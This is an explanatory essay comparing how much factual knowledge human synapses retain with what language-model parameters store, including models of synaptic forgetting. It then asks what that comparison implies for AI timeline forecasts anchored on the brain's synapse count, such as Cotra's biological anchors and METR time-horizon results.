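The brain's learning rule may be worse than backpropagation. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, neuroscientists have proposed many rules that a real synapse could follow, and all of them do worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Hinton doubts that the brain uses backpropagation, partly because he sees no way for the brain to work backward through past moments while also keeping up with new images from the eyes. But Fusi (2021) notes in *Memory capacity of neural network models* that several groups are developing more biologically plausible versions of backpropagation. Networks trained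 with backpropagation also contain artificial neurons that respond much like real ones. Nobody knows the brain's rule, so nobody can say whether it is worse or by how much.

### A lifetime of reading

Someone who reads for an hour a day for 60 years, at 300 words a minute, reads about 394 million words:

300 words × 60 minutes × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 394 million words

That is around 530 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 30,000 times as many.

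How much a person reads limits how many facts they can get from books, however good their memory is. Allen-Zhu and Li assumed that encyclopedias and textbooks contain a little under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. A person who read nothing else, never came across the same fact twice and forgot nothing would learn about 270 million bits. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is about 0.000003 bits per synapse, less than the 0.00001 implied by Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers.

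People also learn facts from conversation, lessons and television. If these supplied nine times as much as reading, a person with perfect memory would retain 2.7 billion bits in total. Per synapse, that is still about 74,000 times less than the two bits a model can store per parameter. Even a perfect learning rule couldn't close this gap, because people don't encounter enough facts in a lifetime to fill that many synapses.

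Landauer's measurements suggest that people don't fall far short of the perfect reader, at least at first. He found that people retain about two bits per second of study. At 300 words a minute, or five words a second, that is 0.4 bits per word, more than half of the 0.7 bits available. Some of those bits probably record wording or other details instead of facts, and people forget some of the rest over the years.

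The main objection is that people learn from much more than words. Hinton estimates that the eyes make 5 to 10 billion fixations, or brief pauses on one spot, in a lifetime. Image models often represent a picture with a few hundred tokens. At 300 tokens per fixation, 10 billion fixations would be 3 trillion tokens, the same order of magnitude as Llama 3's training text.

Most of that sensory input is repetitive, though. Someone who spends an afternoon at a desk fixates thousands of times on nearly the same scene. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that people who are deaf or blind do worse on language tasks but often have normal reasoning ability, which would be odd if intelligence depended on the volume of sensory input. People also can't see when a university was founded unless someone has written it down, so for the facts in a quiz, word count is the better measure of intake.

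### Many connections and few examples

Hinton has argued that brains are short of experience, while models are short of parameters. With 100 trillion synapses and 10 billion eye fixations, a person has 10,000 synapses per fixation. Hinton guesses that vision uses a tenth of the synapses, which would still leave 1,000 per fixation. He told AIhub that the brain is optimized for getting as much information as it can out of each example, "not for squeezing as much information as it can into a parameter".

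The imbalance is even greater for text. A person has about 190,000 synapses for every token they read in a lifetime. The largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. That is about 7 million times as much text per connection as a person reads.

Hinton argued that the brain has so many synapses because keeping one alive for a whole lifetime takes much less energy than making one fixation. An animal may also die while gaining new experience. If synapses are easier to maintain than experience is to gain, it makes sense for the brain to have far more synapses than its experience could fill.

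By contrast, Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, describe synapses as requiring a lot of metabolic energy, and expect evolution to avoid giving a neuron many more than it can use efficiently. Both claims could be true, because 100 trillion synapses might together use a lot of the body's energy even if each one is easier to supply than the experience needed to fill it. But Hinton's argument that the brain can sustain a large surplus of synapses depends on how much energy they use, and he gave no figures for that.

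### Learning from one exposure

A model trained on 37 tokens per parameter can learn a lot even if it learns slowly. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 to 1,000 exposures to each fact, whereas people often remember a fact after a few. A birth date carries about 16 bits, so a model that needs 100 exposures to learn one gains about 0.16 bits per exposure. Landauer calculated that people store 10 to 14 bits about a picture to recognize it later. If one look is enough, people gain at least 60 times as much per exposure as the model does.

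This comparison favors people in two ways. Recognizing a picture is easier than recalling a date from a name. People also rehearse what they have learned, and the brain replays earlier activity, so one exposure may give the brain many chances to learn.

The model in the comparison also starts from random parameters, while the person has years of knowledge to build on. At the CBMM panel, Hinton said that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network and conclude that the brain learns more from less. He said the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate is compared with a large language model on a new task. He was referring to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Few-shot learning doesn't show how quickly a model can store facts, because the examples in a prompt don't change its parameters.

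Better evidence comes from what large models retain after training. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a model such as GPT-3 can memorize whole pages of text after training on them once, which few people can do without practicing memory techniques. The essay also notes that larger models improve more than smaller ones from each piece of training text.

People therefore learn more from each exposure than a small model trained from scratch, but not clearly more than a large one. Bigger models learn faster from each example, so the brain's huge number of synapses might be one reason people need so few exposures, even though it also lowers the number of facts they retain per synapse.

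### How new memories overwrite old ones

People take in few facts for each synapse, and they forget many of those. One explanation for the forgetting is that a brain never stops learning, and every new memory changes synapses that older memories depend on.

The Hopfield network avoids this problem only if its weights can grow without limit. The contributions of older memories then stay in the weights in full, and newer ones only add interference. A real synapse, however, has a strongest and a weakest setting, with at most about 26 distinguishable sizes in between.

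According to Fusi, researchers ran into the consequences in the early 1990s, when a team led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build an associative memory on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so fast that the chip could store practically nothing.

The simplest case is a synapse that can only be weak or strong. If a new memory makes it strong, it ends up strong whatever it was before, so the change erases anything earlier memories had recorded there. Suppose each new memory changes a given synapse with probability q. A memory starts out in a share q of the synapses. Each later memory leaves a given synapse alone with probability 1 − q, so after t later memories the share that still records the first one is:

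q × (1 − q)ᵗ

A memory is readable only if it matches the network's synapses better than chance. A memory the network never stored will also match some synapses by luck, and with N synapses this random agreement is about 1 ÷ √N.

For a network with 100 trillion synapses, chance agreement is about one in 10 million. If q is 10%, a new memory starts at a million times that level but falls below it after about 131 newer memories. At one new memory a minute, the network would forget everything more than about two hours old. With 10 billion synapses, a memory would last through about 87 newer ones, so having 10,000 times as many synapses makes memories last only about one and a half times as long.

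Making synapses less likely to change helps memories last but makes each one weaker. If q is one in a million, a memory in the larger network survives about 2.3 million newer ones, or more than four years at one a minute. But it starts only ten times above chance, so recalling it would require a very good cue.

More generally, Amit and Fusi proved in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses* (1994) that when a network keeps learning with synapses of a few fixed strengths, the number of memories it retains can grow as slowly as the logarithm of its size. Fusi and Larry Abbott showed in 2007 that adding intermediate strengths, so that a synapse has m steps between its limits, can extend memory by a factor of at most m², and the growth stays logarithmic. With 26 steps, the 131 memories in the example could become at most about 89,000, or two months' worth at one a minute.

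Amit and Fusi also found that even two-valued synapses can store memories efficiently while learning continues, if only a small share of neurons is active in each memory and the weakening of synapses balances their strengthening. Each new memory then changes few synapses, so it damages few of the other memories. But the full benefit comes only if the share of active neurons shrinks as the network grows. Fusi thinks this is realistic for a local circuit but not for a large part of the brain, so he doubts that sparse activity solves the problem on its own.

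### Synapses that change at several speeds

A synapse could also combine fast and slow parts. Fusi, Patrick Drew and Abbott proposed a version of this in 2005 called the cascade model. Each synapse is still either weak or strong, but it also has a series of hidden states, each making it harder to change than the one before. When a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, it moves to a more stable state without getting any stronger. The flexible synapses can then record new memories strongly, while the stable ones preserve older memories.

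In a simple synapse, a memory fades exponentially, losing the same share of its strength each time a new memory is stored. In the cascade model, the loss slows as the memory ages, and a memory ten times as old is about ten times as faint (*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, 2024).

Marcus Benna and Fusi improved on this in *Computational principles of biological memory*. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, so strengthening the synapse adds liquid there and weakening it removes some. The liquid then seeps along the row into larger and larger beakers through narrower and narrower tubes. Later memories quickly change the level in the first beaker but hardly affect the large ones at the far end, and liquid flowing back from those moves the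 first beaker toward its older level.

With the right sizes of beakers and tubes in Benna and Fusi's model, a memory 100 times as old is only ten times as faint, compared with 100 times in the cascade model. Each synapse needs few beakers because every added beaker multiplies how long memories last. Benna and Fusi simulated 5.4 billion synapses with 4 to 10 beakers each. The slowest beaker can work with only two levels, which is biologically plausible because a molecular switch with two stable positions can hold its setting for years.

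The different kinds of synapse benefit very differently from a larger network:

| Kind of synapse | Memory lifetime grows with | Gain from 10,000 times as many synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, changes easily | log N | About 1.5 times |
| Two strengths, changes rarely | √N | 100 times |
| Cascade model | √N | 100 times |
| Row of beakers | N ÷ log N | About 7,000 times |
| Unlimited strengths | N | 10,000 times |

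Benna and Fusi estimate that, in a brain with 100 trillion synapses, their design could hold almost 10 million times as many memories as earlier models with limited synaptic strengths. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that something can read every relevant synapse directly, although a real neuron receives signals only through its own synapses. The estimate also counts only synapses that change independently. In a network whose neurons all connect to one another, there are about as many of these as there are neurons, far fewer than the total number of synapses.

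Some biological evidence fits these models. Synapses become more resistant to weakening after many strengthening signals in a row, as both designs predict. Fusi mentions more than 1,000 different proteins on the receiving side of excitatory synapses in mammals. Fewer than a tenth of them are receptors for the chemical signals, so a synapse has plenty of machinery to change at more than one speed. The beaker model also reproduces the finding that people remember better when they space out practice.

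None of this shows that synapses follow either design. Benna and Fusi suggested testing this directly by strengthening and weakening one synapse at random about 1,000 times and measuring how long its strength keeps resembling earlier values. Their model predicts that this resemblance fades with the logarithm of time, more slowly than in the other models.

### How much overwriting costs in bits

A network that forgets quickly doesn't necessarily hold little information. Barrett and van Rossum calculated how many bits a neuron with two-valued synapses can hold while it keeps learning. The neuron had to tell patterns it had seen from new ones. With few synapses and evenly split patterns, it stored up to 0.11 bits per synapse. Synapses with unlimited strengths stored about the same amount on this task.

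At 0.11 bits per synapse, a brain would hold 11 trillion bits, or 11,000 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Constant overwriting alone therefore can't explain a figure of 0.00001 bits per synapse, unless synapses are much worse at storing information than the ones in this calculation.

The neuron reaches 0.11 bits only if every synapse changes with every new pattern, which means it remembers only the latest one. When patterns are sparse, memories last longer but the neuron stores several times less information. If one input in 200 is active, a memory's signal falls to about a third of its initial strength after roughly 67 newer patterns. This is why theorists such as Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel measure both the number of patterns a network can hold and the bits per synapse. A person could hold a lot of information about the last few hours and still do badly on a quiz about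 things they learned years ago.

Barrett and van Rossum also found that beyond a certain number of synapses per neuron, the total information stored grows only with the square root of the number. With one input in 200 active, this limit is close to 10,000, about the number of synapses that neurons in the hippocampus have. A neuron with 100 times as many synapses as the limit would store only about ten times as much, or a tenth as much per synapse. So if some neurons have more synapses than they can use well, that would explain part of the low figure for people.

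### Why training spares a model this problem

A language model learns under much easier conditions than a person does. Its developers shuffle the training text, so facts of every kind recur throughout training. The released model's parameters are fixed, so text it processes later can't overwrite them.

In an example from Fusi, a simple network learns to read nearly all handwritten digits correctly when it sees them in random order. If it instead sees only 0s and 1s in a first session, only 2s and 3s in a second, and so on through five sessions, it ends up reading 8s and 9s well and the rest little better than by guessing. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. People usually keep old skills better when they learn new ones. For example, someone who learns to drive on snow in winter can still drive on a dry road in summer.

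One remedy is to save some old examples and mix them in with new ones. The brain may do something similar by replaying recent experiences from the hippocampus to the rest of the cortex. These replays would use up some of the brain's learning time, a loss that developers avoid by shuffling their data.

Even without catastrophic forgetting, a network that has been learning for a long time can typically hold less than one that started blank and is still filling up, as Benna and Fusi point out in *Efficient Online Learning with Low Precision Synaptic Variables* (2017). Allen-Zhu and Li measured two bits per parameter in models that started blank, saw each fact up to 1,000 times and then stopped learning. A fairer comparison with people would use a model that reads each fact only a few times, in the order a person would encounter them, and keeps reading other things for decades before being tested.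 Its score would probably be much lower, but the theory can't yet predict how much.

### Forgetting as an aid to generalization

Forgetting might also help people think. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that it makes decisions more flexible. An animal that remembers only that berries grow near water can find them in a new valley, while one that remembers every bush where it once found berries may act on outdated memories.

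This argument draws partly on machine learning, where developers often discourage memorization with methods such as weight decay and dropout. These methods keep a network from retaining a memory that depends on a few exact weights.

These methods seem to reduce storage, but not by enough to explain the gap. Song and Ye used both and measured 0.785 bits per parameter, compared with about 3.6 in experiments by Morris and colleagues. Even if the two methods caused the whole difference, which is unlikely because the experiments differed in other ways, they would account for a factor of less than 5.

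*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives another reason to doubt that forgetting is essential to good generalization. If it were, the best language models should forget a lot, but they memorize more as they get larger and more capable. The essay also cites research on spaced practice in which better memory for facts went along with better understanding.

People may still store some of what they seem to have forgotten. Adults remember almost nothing from early childhood, but experiments can still detect traces of those memories. People react faster to things they saw as small children, recognize blurred pictures of them sooner, or need fewer hints. A quiz doesn't detect these traces, just as it doesn't detect facts that a language model stores but can't recall.

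### Gwern's hypothesis about surplus connections

Gwern, the essay's pseudonymous author, goes further and proposes that the brain's surplus of connections lets people generalize from little data, though he rates this hypothesis "unlikely".

Gwern argues that ordinary training settles on the nearest parameter settings that predict well. Those settings rely on memorized details and shortcuts that work only on familiar problems. Settings that capture the real rule may be very different, and reaching them in small steps would take an enormous amount of data. A network with far more parameters than its data requires could get there by what he calls catapulting, which means taking very large steps that throw it from one set of solutions to another.

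A brain that learned in large steps would remember few facts per synapse, because memorized details depend on precise settings and every large step disturbs them. The brain would perform badly for a long time before it performed well, as children do. It would also need its huge number of connections, because a smaller network might have no workable path between distant solutions.

Much of Gwern's evidence consists of puzzles that the hypothesis would explain, such as why some people have extraordinary memories but weak abstract reasoning. Kim Peek, the model for the main character in *Rain Man*, reportedly memorized every book read to him before he was two, but couldn't explain many common proverbs. Such cases show that a brain can store far more text than most do. But they are poor evidence that memory harms reasoning, because many of these people also had brain injuries or other neurological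 conditions that could have affected their reasoning directly.

Gwern suggests testing the idea first on arithmetic. Researchers would train small models with learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall, then test them on only the hardest 0.1% of problems. Catapulting should make errors on those problems fall faster as models grow, even if the models do worse on easy ones. Researchers could then inspect the models to see whether they had learned a real method of arithmetic or a collection of shortcuts. In another test, a small image classifier trained this way should resist adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to fool a network.

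The full test would involve training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly 100 trillion, on about 100 million words, a quarter of the lifetime's reading calculated above. To find out why people retain few facts per synapse, researchers would also need to train a second model of the same size on the same words in the ordinary way. Both models would store very little per parameter because 100 million words contain few facts. The comparison would support Gwern's hypothesis only if the catapulted model remembered fewer facts than the ordinary one and solved unfamiliar problems better.

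### Other work for synapses

Many synapses store no facts because they are used for seeing, walking, speaking and breathing. This would explain the whole gap only if just one synapse in 200,000 stored facts, or 500 million in the brain. At the density Hinton gave for mouse cortex, those 500 million would fit into half a cubic millimeter.

Other synapses may serve as backup against noise. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* describes experiments in which blocking neural activity or the known mechanisms of learning reduced the rate of synaptic change by half or less. At least half of the change therefore seems to be random drift unrelated to learning, which would gradually erase a memory held in a single synapse.

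Averaging over many synapses reduces noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. If the noise in one synapse were ten times as strong as the signal, it would take 10,000 synapses to bring the noise down to a tenth of the signal. Noise that strong could use up a large part of the surplus, but the experiments on drift don't show how many synapses the brain uses for each bit.

Extra synapses can also make a memory easier to recall. In Fusi's models, a memory that barely stands out from chance can be recalled only with an almost exact cue. With 100 times as many synapses, the memory stands out ten times as far, and a cue that resembles it only a tenth as closely is enough. This helps a person recognize an old friend from a half-heard voice, but the capacity ratio measures only how many bits the synapses hold, not how easily a poor cue can retrieve them.

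The brain's resistance to damage is harder to connect to how it stores facts. People who lost half their brain in childhood learned most of what they know afterward, so their good development doesn't show that the brain keeps spare copies of its knowledge. Gwern also notes that researchers have had trouble finding injuries that lower general intelligence rather than a particular ability. This suggests that general intelligence doesn't depend on any single small region, but it is weak evidence about where facts are stored.

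### Measurement, models and conjecture

The explanation best supported by measurement is that people take in few facts, and it is the only one large enough to produce nearly the whole gap by itself. These estimates are rough, but even if people took in 100 times as many facts as the most generous estimate above, a perfect memory would still hold less than 1/700 as much per synapse as a model can hold per parameter. Researchers have also measured the drift of synapses and the survival of people with half a brain, but they haven't measured how many synapses serve as backup or how many store facts.

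The case for overwriting comes from mathematical models, which show that a brain needs something better than simple switches to remember for years. The evidence that real synapses work like the cascade or beaker models is indirect. The factor of 4 to 14 for a better learning rule also comes from theory, and from networks much simpler than a brain. Hinton's stronger claim, that machines have a better learning rule than people, is still conjecture because nobody knows which rule the brain uses. The idea that people hold few facts because forgetting helps them generalize is also conjecture, and Gwern's version of it is the most speculative of these explanations.

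## What this means for forecasts that start from the brain's synapse count

Some forecasts of when AI will match people assume that it will need roughly one parameter for each synapse in the brain. If a language model with a hundredth as many connections as the brain can know more than a person, that assumption looks too demanding, and human-level AI could arrive sooner than the forecasts imply. The argument is sound for factual knowledge but much weaker for planning, judgment and quick learning, which matter more to these forecasts.

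### From the brain's computation to a model's size

A parameter-count anchor is an estimate of how many parameters a human-level AI would need, based on some quantity in the brain. The best-known example is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, she treated the brain as a proof of concept, reasoning that whatever amount of computation "trained" the brain should be enough to train a general intelligence.

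Her main estimate gets from computation to size in three steps:

1. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Cotra allowed a transformative model ten times as many, 10¹⁶, given the state of network design in 2020.
2. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input. A model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second.
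3. Dividing 10¹⁶ by that range gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. For her central estimate Cotra divided by about 30, which gives 300 trillion.

She noted that 300 trillion is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, which she put at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. She ended up close to the synapse count even though she started from computation, which she considered easier to compare across different designs. She did use synapses in the second step, drawing on how often each one carries a signal (about 0.1 to 2 times a second) as well as the speed of human speech and reaction times.

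The size then determines how much training the model needs:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. The seconds per data point, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, depend on how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once. A model learning to run a company might have to wait years. This was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made three estimates for a model of the same size:

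| Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 8.8 hours to 32 years | About 1 year | 10³⁸ |

In the first row, each data point takes 32 × 10¹⁶ operations, so 10³¹ operations are enough for about 30 trillion data points, or one for every ten parameters.

Cotra also considered a much smaller model, with one parameter for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. That is 400,000 times fewer than in her main estimate, but the median was 3 × 10³³ operations, only ten times lower than in the middle row. The small model would still perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, and its horizon would be at least a year. She doubted that researchers could design such a model soon, because it would have to use each parameter millions of times per step. Her other two anchors,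 based on the computation in one human lifetime and in the whole of evolution, don't use a parameter count.

Weighing all of these, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15% and her median estimate for its arrival at about 2050, as she recalled in *two year update on my personal ai timelines* (2022). By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

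### Why size matters so much

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a given amount of computation produces the best text predictor when developers use about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For a model with N parameters, that gives:

6 × N × 20N = 120 N²

A model 100 times smaller needs 100 times less text and does 100 times less work on each token, so its training takes 10,000 times less computation:

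| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion (Cotra's central estimate) | 6,000 trillion | 1.1 × 10³¹ |
| 100 trillion (the usual synapse count) | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The top row is close to Cotra's estimate for short horizons, although she wrote two years before the rule existed.

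Converting these differences into years requires a growth rate for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, and a later estimate based on real data was 10.7-fold. A model ten times smaller takes 100 times less computation, which brings the date forward by 3.6 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. A model 100 times smaller brings it forward by 7.2 or 3.9 years.

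Current models depart from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The largest Llama 3 model trained on 37 tokens per parameter, and small models often train on thousands, because a small model is cheaper to run afterward. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also depart from the rule. By one estimate, a model that uses 1/32 of its parameters at a time trains best on about 350 tokens for each parameter in use. If it had 100 trillion parameters, it would use about 3 trillion for each token, and training would take 2 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 60 times fewer than the rule gives. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, adds computation that the rule leaves out. The table therefore shows roughly how steeply training computation rises with size, but it can't reliably predict how much any particular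 model would need.

The rule also combines the size of a brain with the amount of text used to train a language model. Training a 100-trillion-parameter model on the roughly 530 million tokens that a person reads in a lifetime would take only 3 × 10²³ operations, within a factor of a few of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody knows how to make such a model learn well from so little text. But if someone found out, today's computing resources would be enough to train a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and matching the synapse count would cause little delay.

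### Must models approach the synapse count?

A comment on an online forum in 2023 made the case that they must. Its author credited the human cortex with 150 trillion synapses and each synapse with 50 bits: 16 for its strength, as in an ordinary parameter, and 34 for which of 20 billion neurons it leads to. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters of 16 bits each:

(150 trillion × 50) ÷ (175 billion × 16) ≈ 2,700

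The commenter rounded this to a 3,000-fold gap. The memory on Nvidia's leading AI chips had grown from 32 to 80 gigabytes in five years, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 44 years. Someone replied that a company could close it much sooner by spending 3,000 times as much.

The 34-bit figure is too high because most of the 20 billion other neurons are out of any one neuron's reach. Even among near neighbors in the cortex, only about one possible connection in ten exists. Recording which ones exist takes 0.47 bits per possible connection, or 4.7 bits per actual synapse. The 26 or so distinguishable synapse sizes add another 4.7 bits. With 9.4 bits per synapse instead of 50, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 500.

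The gap has also narrowed faster than the comment projected. The largest open model of 2026 has 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. By the commenter's method, the remaining gap is a factor of about 290, which would close in about 15 years if models kept growing at the same pace.

More seriously, a gap in capacity matters only if an AI needs that much capacity. Recent models give some evidence on whether it does. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and that horizons double about every 3.6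 months.

Those models almost certainly have far fewer than 100 trillion parameters. Estimates of their size from tests of obscure facts are rough, but the computation used in training also limits how large they can be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That is enough for about 0.9 trillion parameters under the 20-token rule, or about 7 trillion using the figures above for a mixture-of-experts model.

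Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. A reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more computation. But model size grows only with the square root of computation, so even ten times as much would raise the two figures to about 3 trillion and 22 trillion.

Models with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses do software work that takes a skilled person more than a day, so a network doesn't need close to 100 trillion parameters to handle long tasks. The same models do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.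 Good judgment might still require a much larger network, or it might require better training, since reinforcement learning is hardest to apply to these tasks. The METR results can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also don't show which of Cotra's horizons is right, though Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to rule out the shortest. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience the model needs for each piece of feedback in training. A model could learn from feedback on short steps and still become able to do long tasks.

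### Does knowing more with less lower the requirement?

Another participant in the 2023 discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, arguing that ChatGPT's weights were "probably worth more than a human synapse" because it gave answers that very few people could produce without help. Hinton's argument about knowledge and connections supports the same conclusion. If one parameter can do what many synapses do, a count of synapses overstates how many parameters an AI needs.

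By the central estimate, a well-trained model stores 200,000 times as much knowledge per parameter as a person retains per synapse. Dividing the brain's 100 trillion synapses by 200,000 gives a model with 500 million parameters, which would take only 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train at 20 tokens per parameter. Taken literally as a forecast, this is absurd, because models of that size have existed for years and none can do a person's job.

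The calculation fails because facts account for so little of the anchor's 100 trillion parameters. English Wikipedia and textbooks could fit in about 7 billion parameters, which is 0.007% of that total. A forecaster who thinks an AI needs 100 trillion parameters must need nearly all of them for something other than facts, so learning that facts take few parameters to store barely changes the estimate.

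Facts could still take up much of a trillion-parameter model, and a model that skipped them might manage with fewer parameters. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models that came close to this. They replaced the names of people, places and organizations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184, so that a model could learn how biographies work without learning anything about Marie Curie. For each of these models they trained an ordinary one of the same design on the original text. The results below, in percent correct, are for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

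| Test | Ordinary model | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| The same test with relevant text supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| Questions that take several steps (StrategyQA) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| How physical objects behave (PIQA) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

The models without names lost nearly all their recall of facts about particular people and places, and did better on everything else. So a model can reason at this modest level without storing many such facts.

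The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether a model without facts can be smaller. Among models trained on 2.5 billion tokens, one with 360 million parameters and no names scored about the same on the last three tests as an ordinary one with 1.7 billion, which suggests that a model without facts could be about a fifth of the size. But on SQuAD, where a model must find the answer in a passage, the small one scored 22.0% and the large one 55.9%. Increasing the size of the models without names from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters also raised their SQuAD score from 16.1% to 59.8%. These models had few facts about named things to store, so the extra parameters must have helped in some other way.

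All these models are tiny by current standards, and Cohen and colleagues trained them further on each test before scoring them. They also kept dates, numbers and general knowledge such as what dogs eat. Nobody has trained a large model this way and given it a day-long programming task.

Anthropic's figures offer a view of larger models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it falls as the model stores more facts and patterns. Kaplan's post compares it with an index of overall capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

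| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but ranked below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal text-prediction losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Further training can evidently improve skill a lot while barely changing how well the underlying model predicts text. This weakens the case for forecasts based on any fixed number of parameters, but it doesn't show that parameters support skill better than synapses do.

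The surplus of synapses might also explain why people can learn from a few examples. If so, an AI that has to learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee might need a far larger network than one that only has to store facts, and we couldn't estimate how large from the number of facts it stores per parameter.

### Are parameters and synapses comparable at all?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method, partly because he didn't trust the brain as a guide to what AI would need. Others object specifically to equating synapses with parameters, but they disagree about whether this overstates or understates the brain's parameter count. In one forum exchange, a participant argued that describing a synapse takes several parameters, for its strength, recovery time and sensitivity to different chemicals. Another replied that the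 brain probably trains many of its synapses poorly, so that the effective number is well below 100 trillion.

Comparing synapses and parameters for a single ability, such as language, gives a rough test of whether the two are equivalent. A 2022 estimate assumed 16 billion neurons in the cortex, with 1,000 synapses each. It placed 400 to 700 million of those neurons in Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions best known for language, which gives 400 to 700 billion synapses. Google's largest language model at the time, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters. By this comparison, a parameter and a synapse looked about equal, and a model of the whole brain would need only 10 to 30 trillion parameters. Under the 20-token rule, training it would take 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ operations, at most a tenth of what 100 trillion parameters would need.

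The match doesn't hold for hearing. The same method gives the auditory cortex 700 billion to a trillion synapses, but OpenAI's Whisper transcribed speech nearly as well as people do, using only 1.2 billion parameters, about 600 to 800 times fewer. However, people use their auditory cortex for much more than transcription, such as telling where a sound came from. The language comparison has the opposite problem, because PaLM also wrote code and answered questions about history, which people don't do with two language areas alone. The estimate also used the low end of an uncertain range, 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Developers have since matched older models' test scores with much smaller models, which changes the apparent ratio of synapses to parameters again.

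If the exchange rate between synapses and parameters ranges from one to several hundred depending on the ability, the brain's synapse count can't serve as a target for model size. Nor is it an upper limit, because nobody has measured the rate for judgment or for learning a new job.

### What a forecaster can change

The clearest change is to stop treating the synapse count as the minimum number of parameters a model needs for broad knowledge. A forecaster can instead estimate that number by dividing the bits to be stored by a realistic figure for bits per parameter. For an encyclopedia, this gives billions of parameters instead of trillions.

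A forecaster has good reason to give more weight than Cotra did in 2020 to sizes between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters for AI that can do most human work. Models of roughly that size can already do a lot of it, including tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. The 200,000-fold gap in stored facts is almost no additional evidence for these sizes. The range should also stay wide, because if a trillion parameters and 10²⁶ operations were enough by themselves, the models of 2026 would already have the judgment they lack on METR's harder tests.

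Lowering the assumed model size can also count the same progress twice. Cotra's figures are for 2020 training methods, and her forecast lowers the required computation each year as methods improve. If today's models do more with fewer parameters because of better methods, the forecast already includes that gain under algorithmic progress. A forecaster can assume a smaller model or credit the better methods, but shouldn't do both for the same improvement.

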